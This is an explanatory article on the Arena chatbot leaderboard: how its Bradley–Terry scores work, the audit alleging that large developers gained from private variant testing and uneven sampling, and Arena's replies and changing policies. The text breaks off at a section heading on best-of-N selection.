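# Unequal access to AI evaluation data: overfitting and industry concentration

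## How preference leaderboards work and what data they give developers

Unequal access to AI evaluation data means that some developers of AI models learn much more than their competitors from the tests that rank those models. Evaluation data includes a model's score, and can also include the test questions, rival models' answers and people's opinions of those answers. A developer can use this data to train its next model or to decide which version of a model to release. People disagree about whether unequal access distorts rankings and strengthens the largest companies, and much of the evidence comes from one website, Arena.

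The preference leaderboard Arena ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. Most other tests consist of fixed questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the site's founding paper, argues that such tests miss open-ended use and that their questions can end up in training data. Arena's users submit new questions every day, and the ranking needs no answer key.

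LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at UC Berkeley and several other universities, opened the site in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models using 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B at the top. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. In May 2024, LMSYS still said the project relied on donated money and computing credits. The project has since become a company, first called LMArena and since 2026 called Arena, and it sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

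Those developers have reason to care about their rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for comparing generative models and say it greatly influences the press, the industry and academic research. LMArena has told its users that their preferences already affect how developers train models and which ones they release. The company benefits from that claim, but the way it tests unreleased models makes the claim plausible.

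### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle begins when a user types a prompt, on any subject and in any language. Arena draws two models and sends the prompt to both. Their answers appear side by side without the models' names, and the user can vote at once or continue the conversation until one model seems better. The user can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

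Arena stores the whole exchange. How much the two developers see depends first on where their models run. Many developers serve their models through their own API, which lets outside software send requests to their servers. These developers receive every prompt Arena sends to their models, including follow-up questions, and can keep the models' answers. Cohere, the AI company that employs most of the audit's authors, collected 567,319 prompts this way between November 2024 and April 2025. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers doesn't receive the prompts directly. Singh and colleagues report that such developers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the records involving their models.

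Arena holds the rival's answer and the vote, which do not pass through the API, and its policy determines who else gets them. In 2024 LMSYS offered developers, on request, records of their own models' battles, with prompts, answers and votes but sometimes without the opponent's name. These came from the 20% of its vote data that it planned to publish anyway. It held back the rest to limit overfitting, which means improving on one test in ways that do not carry over to other uses. This limit on sharing could not apply to prompts that had already reached a developer's own servers. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives no percentage. Under it, Arena periodically publishes portions of its data and shares conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests.

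Critics and defenders both call those tests private testing. A developer gives Arena an unreleased model, and Arena enters it in battles under a code name. Once the model has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, Arena tells the developer the result and removes the model. The developer may test several versions of a model, called variants, before choosing among them. If it then releases one, Arena marks that model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles must pair two public models, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80% of battles.

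### From votes to scores

A plain count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two such numbers. On Arena's scale the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is A's Arena score minus B's. Take a lead of 100 points. The exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives A a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 38 points gives about 55%, and a lead of 11 points about 52%, or roughly three more wins than losses in a hundred battles. Even a lead of 400 points leaves the weaker model with one win in eleven.

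Arena uses the formula in reverse to calculate scores from votes. If model A has won 64 of 100 battles against model B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 100 points. If B has also won 64 of 100 against model C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. With hundreds of models and millions of votes, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. The version LMSYS introduced in 2023 counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step it calls purely cosmetic.

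The site's first method also came from chess. Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, which change after every game and so give recent games more weight. In another 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS explained that it switched because it had the full record of every battle and because most language models, unlike chess players, stay the same from one game to the next.

Every score has a margin of error, which is large compared with some of the gaps that people argue about. For a model that is evenly matched with opponents of known strength, 1,000 votes give the win rate to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about seven Arena points, so the score could be off by about 21 points in either direction. A lead of 11 points after 1,000 votes could therefore easily be due to chance. Arena now shows a "rank spread"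 beside each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

### What the scores assume

The Bradley–Terry model produces reliable scores only under certain conditions, and most of the statistical criticism of Arena amounts to a claim that one of these conditions is not met.

The results behind a score must be an unbiased sample of the model's results, but models need not appear equally often. Models differ in their sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which each one appears, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that the site draws often. Arena maintains that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets. But the correction cannot make a score precise when it is based on few votes. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when the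 models had even numbers of comparisons; otherwise a newcomer could look stronger than it was. The correction also cannot account for results that a developer leaves out. If a developer tests five variants and publishes the one with the highest score, reweighting that variant's votes does not correct for its having been selected from five.

Test conditions must also stay stable, because the formula gives each model a single strength, regardless of the prompts or the voters. Arena's users and their prompts change over time. The audit found that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In 2023, LMSYS found that the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was rated 49 points above the June version that had replaced it. The gap might have reflected different test conditions rather than user preference, because the two versions had collected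 most of their votes in different months, against different opponents and perhaps from different users. LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and its win rate held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested the assumption on a much larger scale in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and they conclude that users had become harder to please. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for Arena scores, which depend on comparisons rather than absolute approval. But the result is an average over many pairs, so it would not show whether some models gained from the new mix of prompts while others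 lost.

Finally, the comparisons must form a connected network. In the example above, A and C could be ranked against each other only because both had played B. If B had never played C, the votes would contain no information about how A and C compare. Similarly, the calculation has no unique, finite answer if the models fall into two groups with no battles between them, or if one group wins every battle against the other. Retirement, which takes a model out of new battles, makes both this condition and the previous one harder to meet. It removes links to later models and leaves the retired model with a score from an earlier mix of prompts.

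### Four kinds of privileged access

Complaints about unequal access often run together advantages that work differently and would need different remedies.

One advantage is more test traffic. A developer whose models appear in more battles, and which serves them through its own API, sees more of what Arena's users ask. Its share of the traffic grows with the number of models it has on the site and with their sampling rates. Arena says it typically samples public models uniformly, with adjustments. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave new and leading models as examples of those it might show more often. The traffic consists mainly of prompts, so a developer can learn from it what the test is like but not which answers won.

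Each private test run gives the developer a score. A developer that tests ten variants learns how the public rates ten ways of building or tuning its model, compared with one for a competitor that tests a single variant. Each variant also attracts its own prompts, so private testing gives the developer more user traffic.

Older kinds of tests use fixed questions, which the organisers keep secret so that nobody can train on them. A developer that has seen the questions has an advantage because it can prepare for them. Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, but a developer with a large sample of past prompts can guess what future users will ask.

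The last kind of access does not depend on an evaluator. A company with a popular chatbot can see what its own customers ask, which answers they rate well, and when they try again or give up. A leaderboard can change its rules on traffic and private tests, but it cannot control what a company learns from its own product. Chiang and colleagues noted in 2024 that studies using live human feedback to train models were typically limited to specific organisations, and they offered Arena as an open alternative. On this view, Arena narrows a gap that would exist without it.

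### Why a score rises

When a developer with privileged access climbs the ranking, the cause may be a better model, luck, or a close fit with this one test. Readers can't tell which from the published score alone.

Publishing only the top result among N variants is called best-of-N selection, and it can raise a developer's score by chance alone. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, on the live site without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so chance is enough to explain the gap. A developer that could publish only the higher score would have gained 17 points over the lower one without changing the model.

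A model can be better suited to Arena's users, and so win more battles there, without being more useful to a hospital or a law firm. Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and their questions reflect their interests. One public sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voters may also prefer answers of a certain length or layout, and Arena offers rankings that adjust for style. A developer that knows these interests and preferences can train a model to suit them, or pick whichever of its variants happens to suit them.

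Real improvements to a model also help people who use it outside the leaderboard. For example, a developer might learn from Arena's prompts that its model handles Korean badly and fix the problem, which would improve the model for Korean speakers everywhere. There is no sharp distinction between this kind of improvement and merely fitting the model to Arena, because the difference depends on how closely Arena's users resemble the model's intended users.

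The three causes affect later results differently. A gain from selected luck fades as new votes accumulate, because the same chance result is unlikely to recur. A gain from fit persists with new votes on Arena but comes with little or no gain on other tests, whereas real improvement raises scores on both. Identifying the cause of a higher Arena score therefore requires new votes on the released model and results from tests for which the developer had no special data.

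## The case that unequal access distorts rankings and favours large developers

Critics of Arena argue that a few large developers have several kinds of privileged access, and that each kind leads to more of the others. A company with many models on the site receives more prompts and more private results, which it can use to climb the ranking, and a high rank then puts its models into more battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, makes this argument, and later critics rely heavily on its numbers.

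*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, an outside researcher's proposal to release all of the site's data, argues that the unfairness arises because some developers can train on the test task much more than others. The complaint is about this difference, not about learning from a test, so the relevant evidence is a comparison between developers. Arena has published each developer's share of battles, and the auditors compiled their own comparison, which also covers sampling rates and private tests.

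### An audit by competitors

The audit began with a complaint about sampling. In October 2024 Cohere entered Aya Expanse, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), in Arena. It seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Cohere's researchers asked the organisers about this in November and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at a time. In December Arena published a policy that, according to the auditors, committed it to a consistent sampling rate across models. The researchers kept seeing uneven rates and unfamiliar code names, and began to collect data systematically.

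Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Another has a post at the Allen Institute for AI (Allen AI), a non-profit that also enters models on Arena. Both organisations would gain if Arena gave open models more battles. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions and says that this experience prompted the study. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted that disclosure at length in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). He called the paper "quite a salty" one but took its main complaint seriously. The authors' interest is a stronger reason to scrutinise which statistics they chose to emphasise than to doubt their counts, because much of the underlying data is public and the paper lists the code names they found.

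### Tracing the code names

The audit covers 2 million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers, mainly from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the battle records came from files Arena had published, and Cohere obtained another 43,729 by requesting records of its own models. Leaderboard snapshots showed how many battles each public model had played.

Neither source revealed private tests, because Arena appears to remove them before it releases data. The auditors therefore wrote a script that took part in 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It asked both anonymous models "Who are you?", followed by an easy question that both would probably answer correctly, such as the capital of England, and then voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking. After the vote,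 the site showed only a code name for an unreleased model, such as "kronus", but the model's answer often named its maker, for example "Llama, trained by Meta."

The auditors used this method to trace 64 private models to ten developers, but could not place another 14. The method can misattribute a model that has learned to call itself by another model's name. Several of Arena's own code-named models identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the auditors reassigned them based on their code names. The amount of evidence also varies between models. Kronus identified itself as Meta's 73 times, but the seven models called "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times in total, two of them only once each. Without those seven, Meta would still have had 20 private variants on the main leaderboard, twice as many as any other developer.

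### Who received the data

The auditors estimated each developer's share of the data by counting how often its models appeared. Arena had collected about 3 million votes, each on a battle between two models, so there were about 6 million appearances. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of them and Google's for 19.2%. All proprietary models together had 61.4%, with a monthly share that ranged from 54.3% to 70.1%. The 83 open-weight models had 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models, defined as those with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, had 8.9%.

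The audit found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley combined. The gap reflects how many models each group entered as much as how Arena treated them. During the auditors' visits, Google had 15 public models on the site and OpenAI had nine.

Data per model is a fairer measure of Arena's part in the gap. If the 119 remaining models were all proprietary, as the audit's three categories imply, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one. These differences are substantial but much smaller than 68 to one. The ratios also depend on how long each model stayed on the site, and the auditors found that Arena had almost stopped sampling many open models.

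In other respects the headline shares understate the imbalance. Since each prompt goes to two models, a developer with a fifth of all appearances could have seen up to two-fifths of all prompts, minus any overlap from battles between its own models. The published counts also seem to omit private tests. The makers of many open-weight models never received the prompts their models answered, because the models ran on other companies' servers. The 29.7% is therefore an upper limit on what open-weight developers obtained directly.

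### Who appeared most often

According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Arena changes how often it draws each model as models come and go. If it drew equally from 40 models, each would appear in 5% of battles. The auditors used their own visits to estimate the actual sampling rates, and reported the highest single-day rate for any of each developer's models. The table shows these peaks for nine developers, along with the number of private variants found on the main leaderboard.

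| Developer | Most-sampled model | Battles that day | Sampling rate | Private variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% | 2 |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% | 1 |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% | 27 |
| Amazon | raspberry-exp-beta-v1 (private) | 27 of 165 | 16.4% | 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% | none found |
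| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% | 4 |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% | none found |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1 |

The tenfold gap between Google or OpenAI and Reka, a small start-up, is one of the audit's most striking results, but it compares their best days rather than typical ones. Google had 25 public and private models that could each produce a high figure by chance, while Reka had one. Reporting the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the result, the same problem the auditors find in best-of-N selection. The daily samples were also small, so enigma's true rate on its best day probably lay between 27% and 42%, and the Reka model's between 1% and 8%. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but "ten times as often" is too precise.

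Arena didn't simply favour certain companies either. The highest measured sampling rate for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model almost a year old, was 1.7%, lower than for any of Allen AI's models. GPT-4.5 reached its peak the day after its release. Both examples fit LMArena's (2025) explanation that it shows the best and newest models more often because users want to try them and new models need votes quickly. But newness doesn't account for every difference. In March 2025, Google and Allen AI both released open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 peaked at 10.6% and Allen AI's OLMo 2 at 3.3%.

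The auditors object that this practice contradicts what Arena said earlier. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing the pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the scores. That rule would also favour new models until their scores settled, but it would not give a model extra battles merely for leading. The auditors found no sign that Arena was using the rule.

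Arena receives a limited number of votes, and it samples unreleased models heavily because it treats them as new. A developer with many private variants therefore gains prompts and takes battles away from other developers' public models. On 31 January 2025, two of Google's private models, enigma and goblin, took 88 of the 304 places (29%) in the battles that the auditors sampled.

### Who tested in private

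Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It tested another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. The auditors found ten private models from Google, seven from Amazon and none from any academic lab. Cohere's four private models came from the auditors' own experiments, and the auditors say Cohere had never tested privately before.

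These counts come from three months that included a major launch by Meta, so they do not show how much each company tests in an ordinary year. They are also incomplete. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists nine private tests by Cohere from January to the end of April, while the auditors list six up to the end of March. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary names it among the companies that benefited most from extensive private testing, but the auditors found only two OpenAI variants on the main leaderboard, half as many as they entered themselves.

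Private testing was clearly common. LMArena's anniversary post reports more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models since the site opened, alongside more than 400 public models. The two sides dispute whether all developers knew what they could do. Singh and colleagues call the policy undisclosed, and LMArena replies that it has been public since March 2024. The documents partly support each side. LMSYS's 2024 policy describes private tests and states that only the developer receives the result, but it does not mention that one developer may test many variants at once. LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in mid-2025, does so. A small developer who read the rules in 2024 would have known that private tests existed, but not that a competitor might be running two dozen.

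Critics object that every extra variant gives its developer another score to choose from, and that readers of the leaderboard cannot tell how many scores the developer rejected. Singh and colleagues ran simulations and entered duplicate models to estimate the resulting gain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) later used the figure of 27 variants in its own estimate, based on 4,676 Arena battles. When Arena answered that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, Willison pointed out that this missed the problem, because the developer can choose which model to release by its score. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those left out.

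The model ranked on a leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use, as happened with Llama 4. Meta took second place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed substantially from the model it released for download. In the conference version of their abstract, Singh and colleagues still describe the 27 variants and the second place but no longer name Meta. The episode has damaged Arena's reputation, but it remains influential. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), computer scientists expressed doubts about leaderboards, and one cited the Llama 4 case, but they still used leaderboards as a rough guide.

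### From test traffic to rank and back

The critics combine these advantages into a loop. It has four links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The link between how many variants a developer tests and how many prompts it collects is the best documented. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts on Arena when it had one private variant there and 19.4% when it had three, so its share grew roughly in proportion to the number of variants. This was one company's experience over a short period, but extra variants would bring any developer more prompts, even if none of them were an improvement.

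How much of this traffic a developer keeps depends on whether it hosts its own model. If two developers' models each take part in 50,000 battles, a developer that hosts its own receives all 50,000 prompts. Under the policy in force during the audit, a developer that doesn't could ask Arena for about 10,000 records, though these would include votes. The auditors could confirm directly that hosting a model gives the developer the prompts, because Cohere's servers had logged them.

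The loop also requires the data to raise a developer's rank, and Singh and colleagues describe two ways it could. First, a company near the end of development usually has several candidate models with different strengths, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one it releases. Second, the prompts can guide training. A developer could train on them directly, write synthetic examples that resemble them, or adjust the mix of its other training data to match what Arena's users ask. Recent prompts are useful for this because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

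All of this is inference, because no one outside a large developer has seen it train on prompts collected from Arena. The auditors say only that such use is "likely", given how much a high rank is worth. They trained a Cohere model on Arena data to show what the data could do, but that is not evidence of what other companies have done. The strongest support comes from LMArena's anniversary post, which says that the site shares data with developers to help them improve their models. Arena repeated that purpose in its April 2026 policy. Outsiders don't know whether developers use this conversation data as Arena intends, or how much it helps them.

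The claim that a high rank in turn brings a model more traffic rests on Arena's own statements that it may sample leading models more often. The audit's figures are consistent with this, since most of the heavily sampled public models come from the companies at the top of the ranking. But leading models are often new as well, and the audit does not separate the two effects. If a model gets extra battles only because it is new, it will lose them within weeks whatever its rank, and rank would then affect traffic less than the critics suppose.

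Nobody has shown the full feedback loop for a single developer, in which prompts gathered by one model improve the next, the improvement raises its rank, and the higher rank brings in more prompts than before. Singh and colleagues report a correlation in which developers with more public models and more battles tend to have higher top scores, but they acknowledge that model capability is an important part of the explanation. A company with more money and more researchers will build better models and more of them, so the correlation would exist even if Arena's data were useless for improving models.

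They also point to November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th, and Google again on the 21st with a different model. A company is unlikely to develop a new model in a week, so they infer that Google had been testing several at once. The inference is reasonable, but it supports the claim about private testing, not the one about training. Google could have used its private scores to choose both models without learning anything from the prompts.

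Part of the critics' case would hold even if no company ever trained on Arena's prompts. A developer that tested 27 variants could still publish the luckiest or best-suited one, and its private models would still take up battles that could have gone to other developers' models. Those advantages would recur with each launch, but they would not grow. A lead on Arena would build on itself only if the data from one round made the next model stronger, and the critics support that step with a plausible mechanism and an experiment on one small model.

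## The case that access is open and the distortion small

In its published reply to the audit, LMArena did not dispute that Meta had tested 27 variants, but it denied shutting anyone else out. It said that every developer had the same right to test, that some made more use of it, and that users got better models as a result. In TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark*, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company, described the audit as full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis".

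### The platform's argument

LMArena says any developer may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, provided the site has capacity. Large developers submit more because they build more. LMArena told TechCrunch that if one company chooses to run more tests than another, this does not mean the second company is treated unfairly.

The best evidence that access is open is Cohere's own testing. LMArena counts nine private tests for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. A site that reserved private testing for favourites would be unlikely to have given a critic more tests than OpenAI. But at least four of the nine were the auditors' own experiments, which they began only after learning that others tested this way. Cohere's example shows that a mid-sized company could get private tests if it asked, but not that every developer knew to ask.

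LMArena's case for sampling some models more than others is that it depends on volunteers. If it sampled equally from every model it has ever listed, visitors would spend most of their time with outdated ones, and many would presumably leave. Every developer's score depends on visitors' votes, so even developers whose models appear less often have an interest in keeping visitors on the site. LMArena also says it favours the best models, regardless of who made them.

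LMArena argues that it is a good thing if private tests help developers build models that millions of people prefer. In its view, a company that tests ten variants and releases the one people like best has used the test as intended. LMArena estimates that luck accounts for about 11 points of the gain after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects new votes to erase those points. It also says the audit's training experiment, which measured progress on a fixed set of questions marked by a language model, is no guide to Arena itself.

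Developers can prepare for LMArena's test to some extent, although LMArena claims they cannot. It argues that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so developers cannot predict them however many variants they run. But the other 30% are not fresh, and a fresh prompt can be a familiar kind of question in new words. Singh and colleagues found similar repetition in Cohere's data, where removing duplicates cut a typical month's prompts by about 20%. LMArena has since made memorising common prompts less useful. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it strengthened a filter that limits the votes counted on the most repeated prompts and discards about 10% of all votes.

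### What the developers said

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment. An engineer at Google DeepMind called part of the audit inaccurate, noting that the team behind Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had sent Arena only one model for private testing. The engineer did not dispute that Google as a whole had sent ten. The audit also attributes only one of the ten to Gemma, so the two accounts agree. TechCrunch later removed the engineer's comment from its article.

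In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta to tune a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that could rank near the top of Arena. The version Meta released had no such tuning and, by Patel's account, ranked 35th. Zuckerberg added that optimising too much for such tests had "led us astray", because it had not produced the assistant that Meta's own users used most or rated highest.

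LMArena maintains that any non-trivial rise in a score must come from a substantial improvement in the model, yet Meta described a large rise that it did not consider an improvement for its own users. Zuckerberg had a motive to belittle a ranking in which his released model had done badly, but the gap between second place and 35th is on record and is much too large to be luck.

### How much of the data went to open models

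LMArena and its critics, Singh and colleagues, largely agree on open models' share of the data, despite their apparent dispute. LMArena gave the share as 40.9%, attributed a figure of 8.8% to the critics, and said they had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In fact, the critics counted those models separately, at 29.7%, and fully open-source ones at 8.9%. The total is 38.6%, only 2.3 points below LMArena's figure. The critics invited the misreading, because their list of main findings compares Google's and OpenAI's shares with the 8.9% and omits the 29.7%.

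Part of the remaining difference may come from how the critics classified models. They treated a model as proprietary if the leaderboard listed its licence as "Other" or left it blank, and some of those models may have been open.

The wording of LMArena's figure also makes it hard to compare with the critics'. LMArena's anniversary post, *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), describes nearly 41% of battles as "involving an open model". The critics count model appearances, of which every battle has two. If open models make up 38.6% of appearances and the site pairs models at random, about 62% of battles will include at least one open model. If only 41% of battles included one, open models would account for about 23% of appearances, a much lower share than the critics found. LMArena's 40.9% is close to the critics' 38.6%, which suggests that LMArena also counted appearances and described them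 loosely.

The two sides nearly agree on the number but define "open" differently. LMArena includes every model that people can download, while the critics reserve "open source" for permissive licences, which excludes open-weight models whose licences forbid commercial use. Neither figure measures how small developers fared, because Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma both count towards the open share.

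### The rules from 2024 to 2026

Arena has rewritten its policy several times since it first set rules for private testing in March 2024. The table compares the May 2024 text, the 2025 promises and policy, and the policy of 30 April 2026.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing several private variants | Not mentioned | Open to all, subject to the system's constraints | Same |
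| Data for a developer after a private test | Score and up to 20% of votes | Score and up to 20% of votes | Score and "conversation data", with no limit stated |
| Data for the public | 20% of votes, with prompts and answers | All votes behind the leaderboard, and some prompts and answers | "A fraction" of the data |
| Score of a model tested before release | No special mark | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel | "Preliminary" until "enough" new votes, whatever the number of variants |
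| Retired models | No list promised | Public list from 15 June | Public list |

LMArena's mid-2025 policy no longer included LMSYS's promise to give developers only data that it would later publish, and by April 2026 Arena had also removed the 20% limit on votes shared with developers. The current wording would allow Arena to give a developer every conversation involving that developer's unreleased model and publish none of them, though there is no evidence that Arena does this. The policy also does not define "conversation data", so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes votes and rival models' answers as well as prompts.

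The public is also promised less data than before. LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The company still says anyone can audit the ranking, but now commits to releasing only part of the data. An outsider could use a sample to check the method but not to reproduce the exact scores.

The rule Arena adopted for marking scores as preliminary is broader than the one it promised. The promised rule, from 2025, had a threshold of more than ten variants. Google had ten, so Meta would have been the only company in the audit's main count to qualify for the mark. The rule Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 covers any model that it tested anonymously before release. It is also vaguer, because it replaces the figure of 2,000 with "enough".

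The mark does not show how many variants the developer tried. The policy also does not specify whether votes from before the release stay in the score. Suppose that 1,000 private votes overstated a model's score by 15 points and 2,000 new votes measured it accurately. If Arena pooled all the votes, the score would be about five points too high. Arena can leave out earlier votes, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

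Arena also changed its rules after the Llama 4 episode. It said at the time that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised new rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

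### What became of the critics' five proposals

Singh and colleagues sent Arena five proposals before they published the audit. Arena has adopted one of them and part of another.

Arena adopted one of the auditors' recommendations and now publishes a list of every model it retires from battles. The auditors had found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles in the spring of 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They also wanted regular figures on how often each model appears, which Arena's policy does not promise.

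Fairer sampling is the proposal that Arena partly adopted. The critics asked it to return to the rule in its own 2024 paper, which was based on the uncertainty in the scores. TechCrunch reported that Arena was receptive and planned a new sampling algorithm. Arena's policy makes a general commitment to uniform sampling but does not mention the 2024 rule. Arena has also removed the policy's April 2026 reference to new and leading models. The current wording allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which is less specific and leaves Arena just as free to favour such models.

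Arena has done more to correct its scores than to equalise exposure to prompts. In July 2025 it improved its reweighting of battles, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. The ranking is therefore less likely to overstate small differences, but the change does not affect who receives the prompts.

The critics also wanted Arena to retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the bottom 30% of each group. They had found that 80% of proprietary models were inactive or retired, against 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source ones. Arena has not adopted the quota, and there is a reasonable case against it. If the weakest proprietary models were stronger than most open ones, a quota would remove them before weaker open models, and scarce votes would go to models that fewer people want. But the critics' complaint that nobody could check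 Arena's criteria is now stronger. Arena's earlier rule at least specified 3,000 votes and more than three developers with better models at the same price or less. Under the current policy, Arena reserves the right to retire models without specifying any such numbers.

Arena has not adopted a cap on private variants either. The critics suggested a limit of three at a time for each developer, but Arena wrote into its policy that developers may test several.

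Arena also refused to publish the scores of all private variants, arguing that it "makes no sense" to show scores for models the public cannot use, because nobody else can test them. This is a fair objection to ranking those models beside public ones, but not to publishing how many private variants preceded a released model. Willison asked for that number, and Arena could publish it without identifying any of the variants. Arena already accepts the critics' principle for public models. It will not stop their tests once they have begun, and it always releases their scores. But the developer of an unreleased model can still withdraw it partway through testing.

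### Equal rules and limited capacity

Arena makes all its assurances about access conditional on its capacity. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it said it was trying to satisfy every request for testing "within our capacity". That capacity consists largely of votes, and the site collected only about 3 million in its first two years, or roughly 4,000 a day. No battle may include two unreleased models, so testing 27 variants at the present minimum of 1,000 votes per model would take 27,000 votes, about a week of the whole site's votes at the average rate. If ten companies each did the same, they would need more than two months of votes, with none left over for battles between public models. Even if every developer has the right to test 27 variants, only a few can do so at any one time.

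How Arena chooses between requests therefore matters, but its policies set no quota or order of priority, and they don't specify whether the developers who now pay it for evaluations come first. The auditors took the absence of academic labs from private testing as a sign that only some developers knew about the option. But those labs may have had few variants to test, or seen little reason for secrecy about models they meant to give away. A record of the requests Arena received and declined would help settle this, but Arena did not include one in its replies to the audit.

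Even if capacity were unlimited, an open rule would benefit developers in proportion to the number of variants they can supply. A lab with one finished model gets one score and one model's share of the prompts. It could produce more variants fairly cheaply by changing the last stages of training, or even submit the same model twice, as Cohere did. But that would use up volunteers' votes on near-copies to keep pace with larger rivals.

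The critics' cap would not make access equal either, since a developer with three variants would still learn more than a developer with one. It would reduce the largest possible gap from 27:1 to 3:1, but it would also deny large companies feedback on some serious candidates and deny users an early look at them. Arena could avoid this by leaving private testing unlimited and basing every published score only on votes cast after release. Developers would then gain nothing from a lucky private result, but those with many variants would still collect more prompts and could still pick the variant that best suited Arena's voters.

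## How much a developer gains by testing many versions in private

A developer that tests several variants on Arena and releases the one with the highest score can gain in two ways. The winning variant may be better than the others, and luck has probably raised its score too. Critics and defenders of private testing both accept this, but their estimates of the gain range from 11 points to about 100. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how many votes each variant receives and how much the variants differ in quality.

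### Why the highest of several scores is too high

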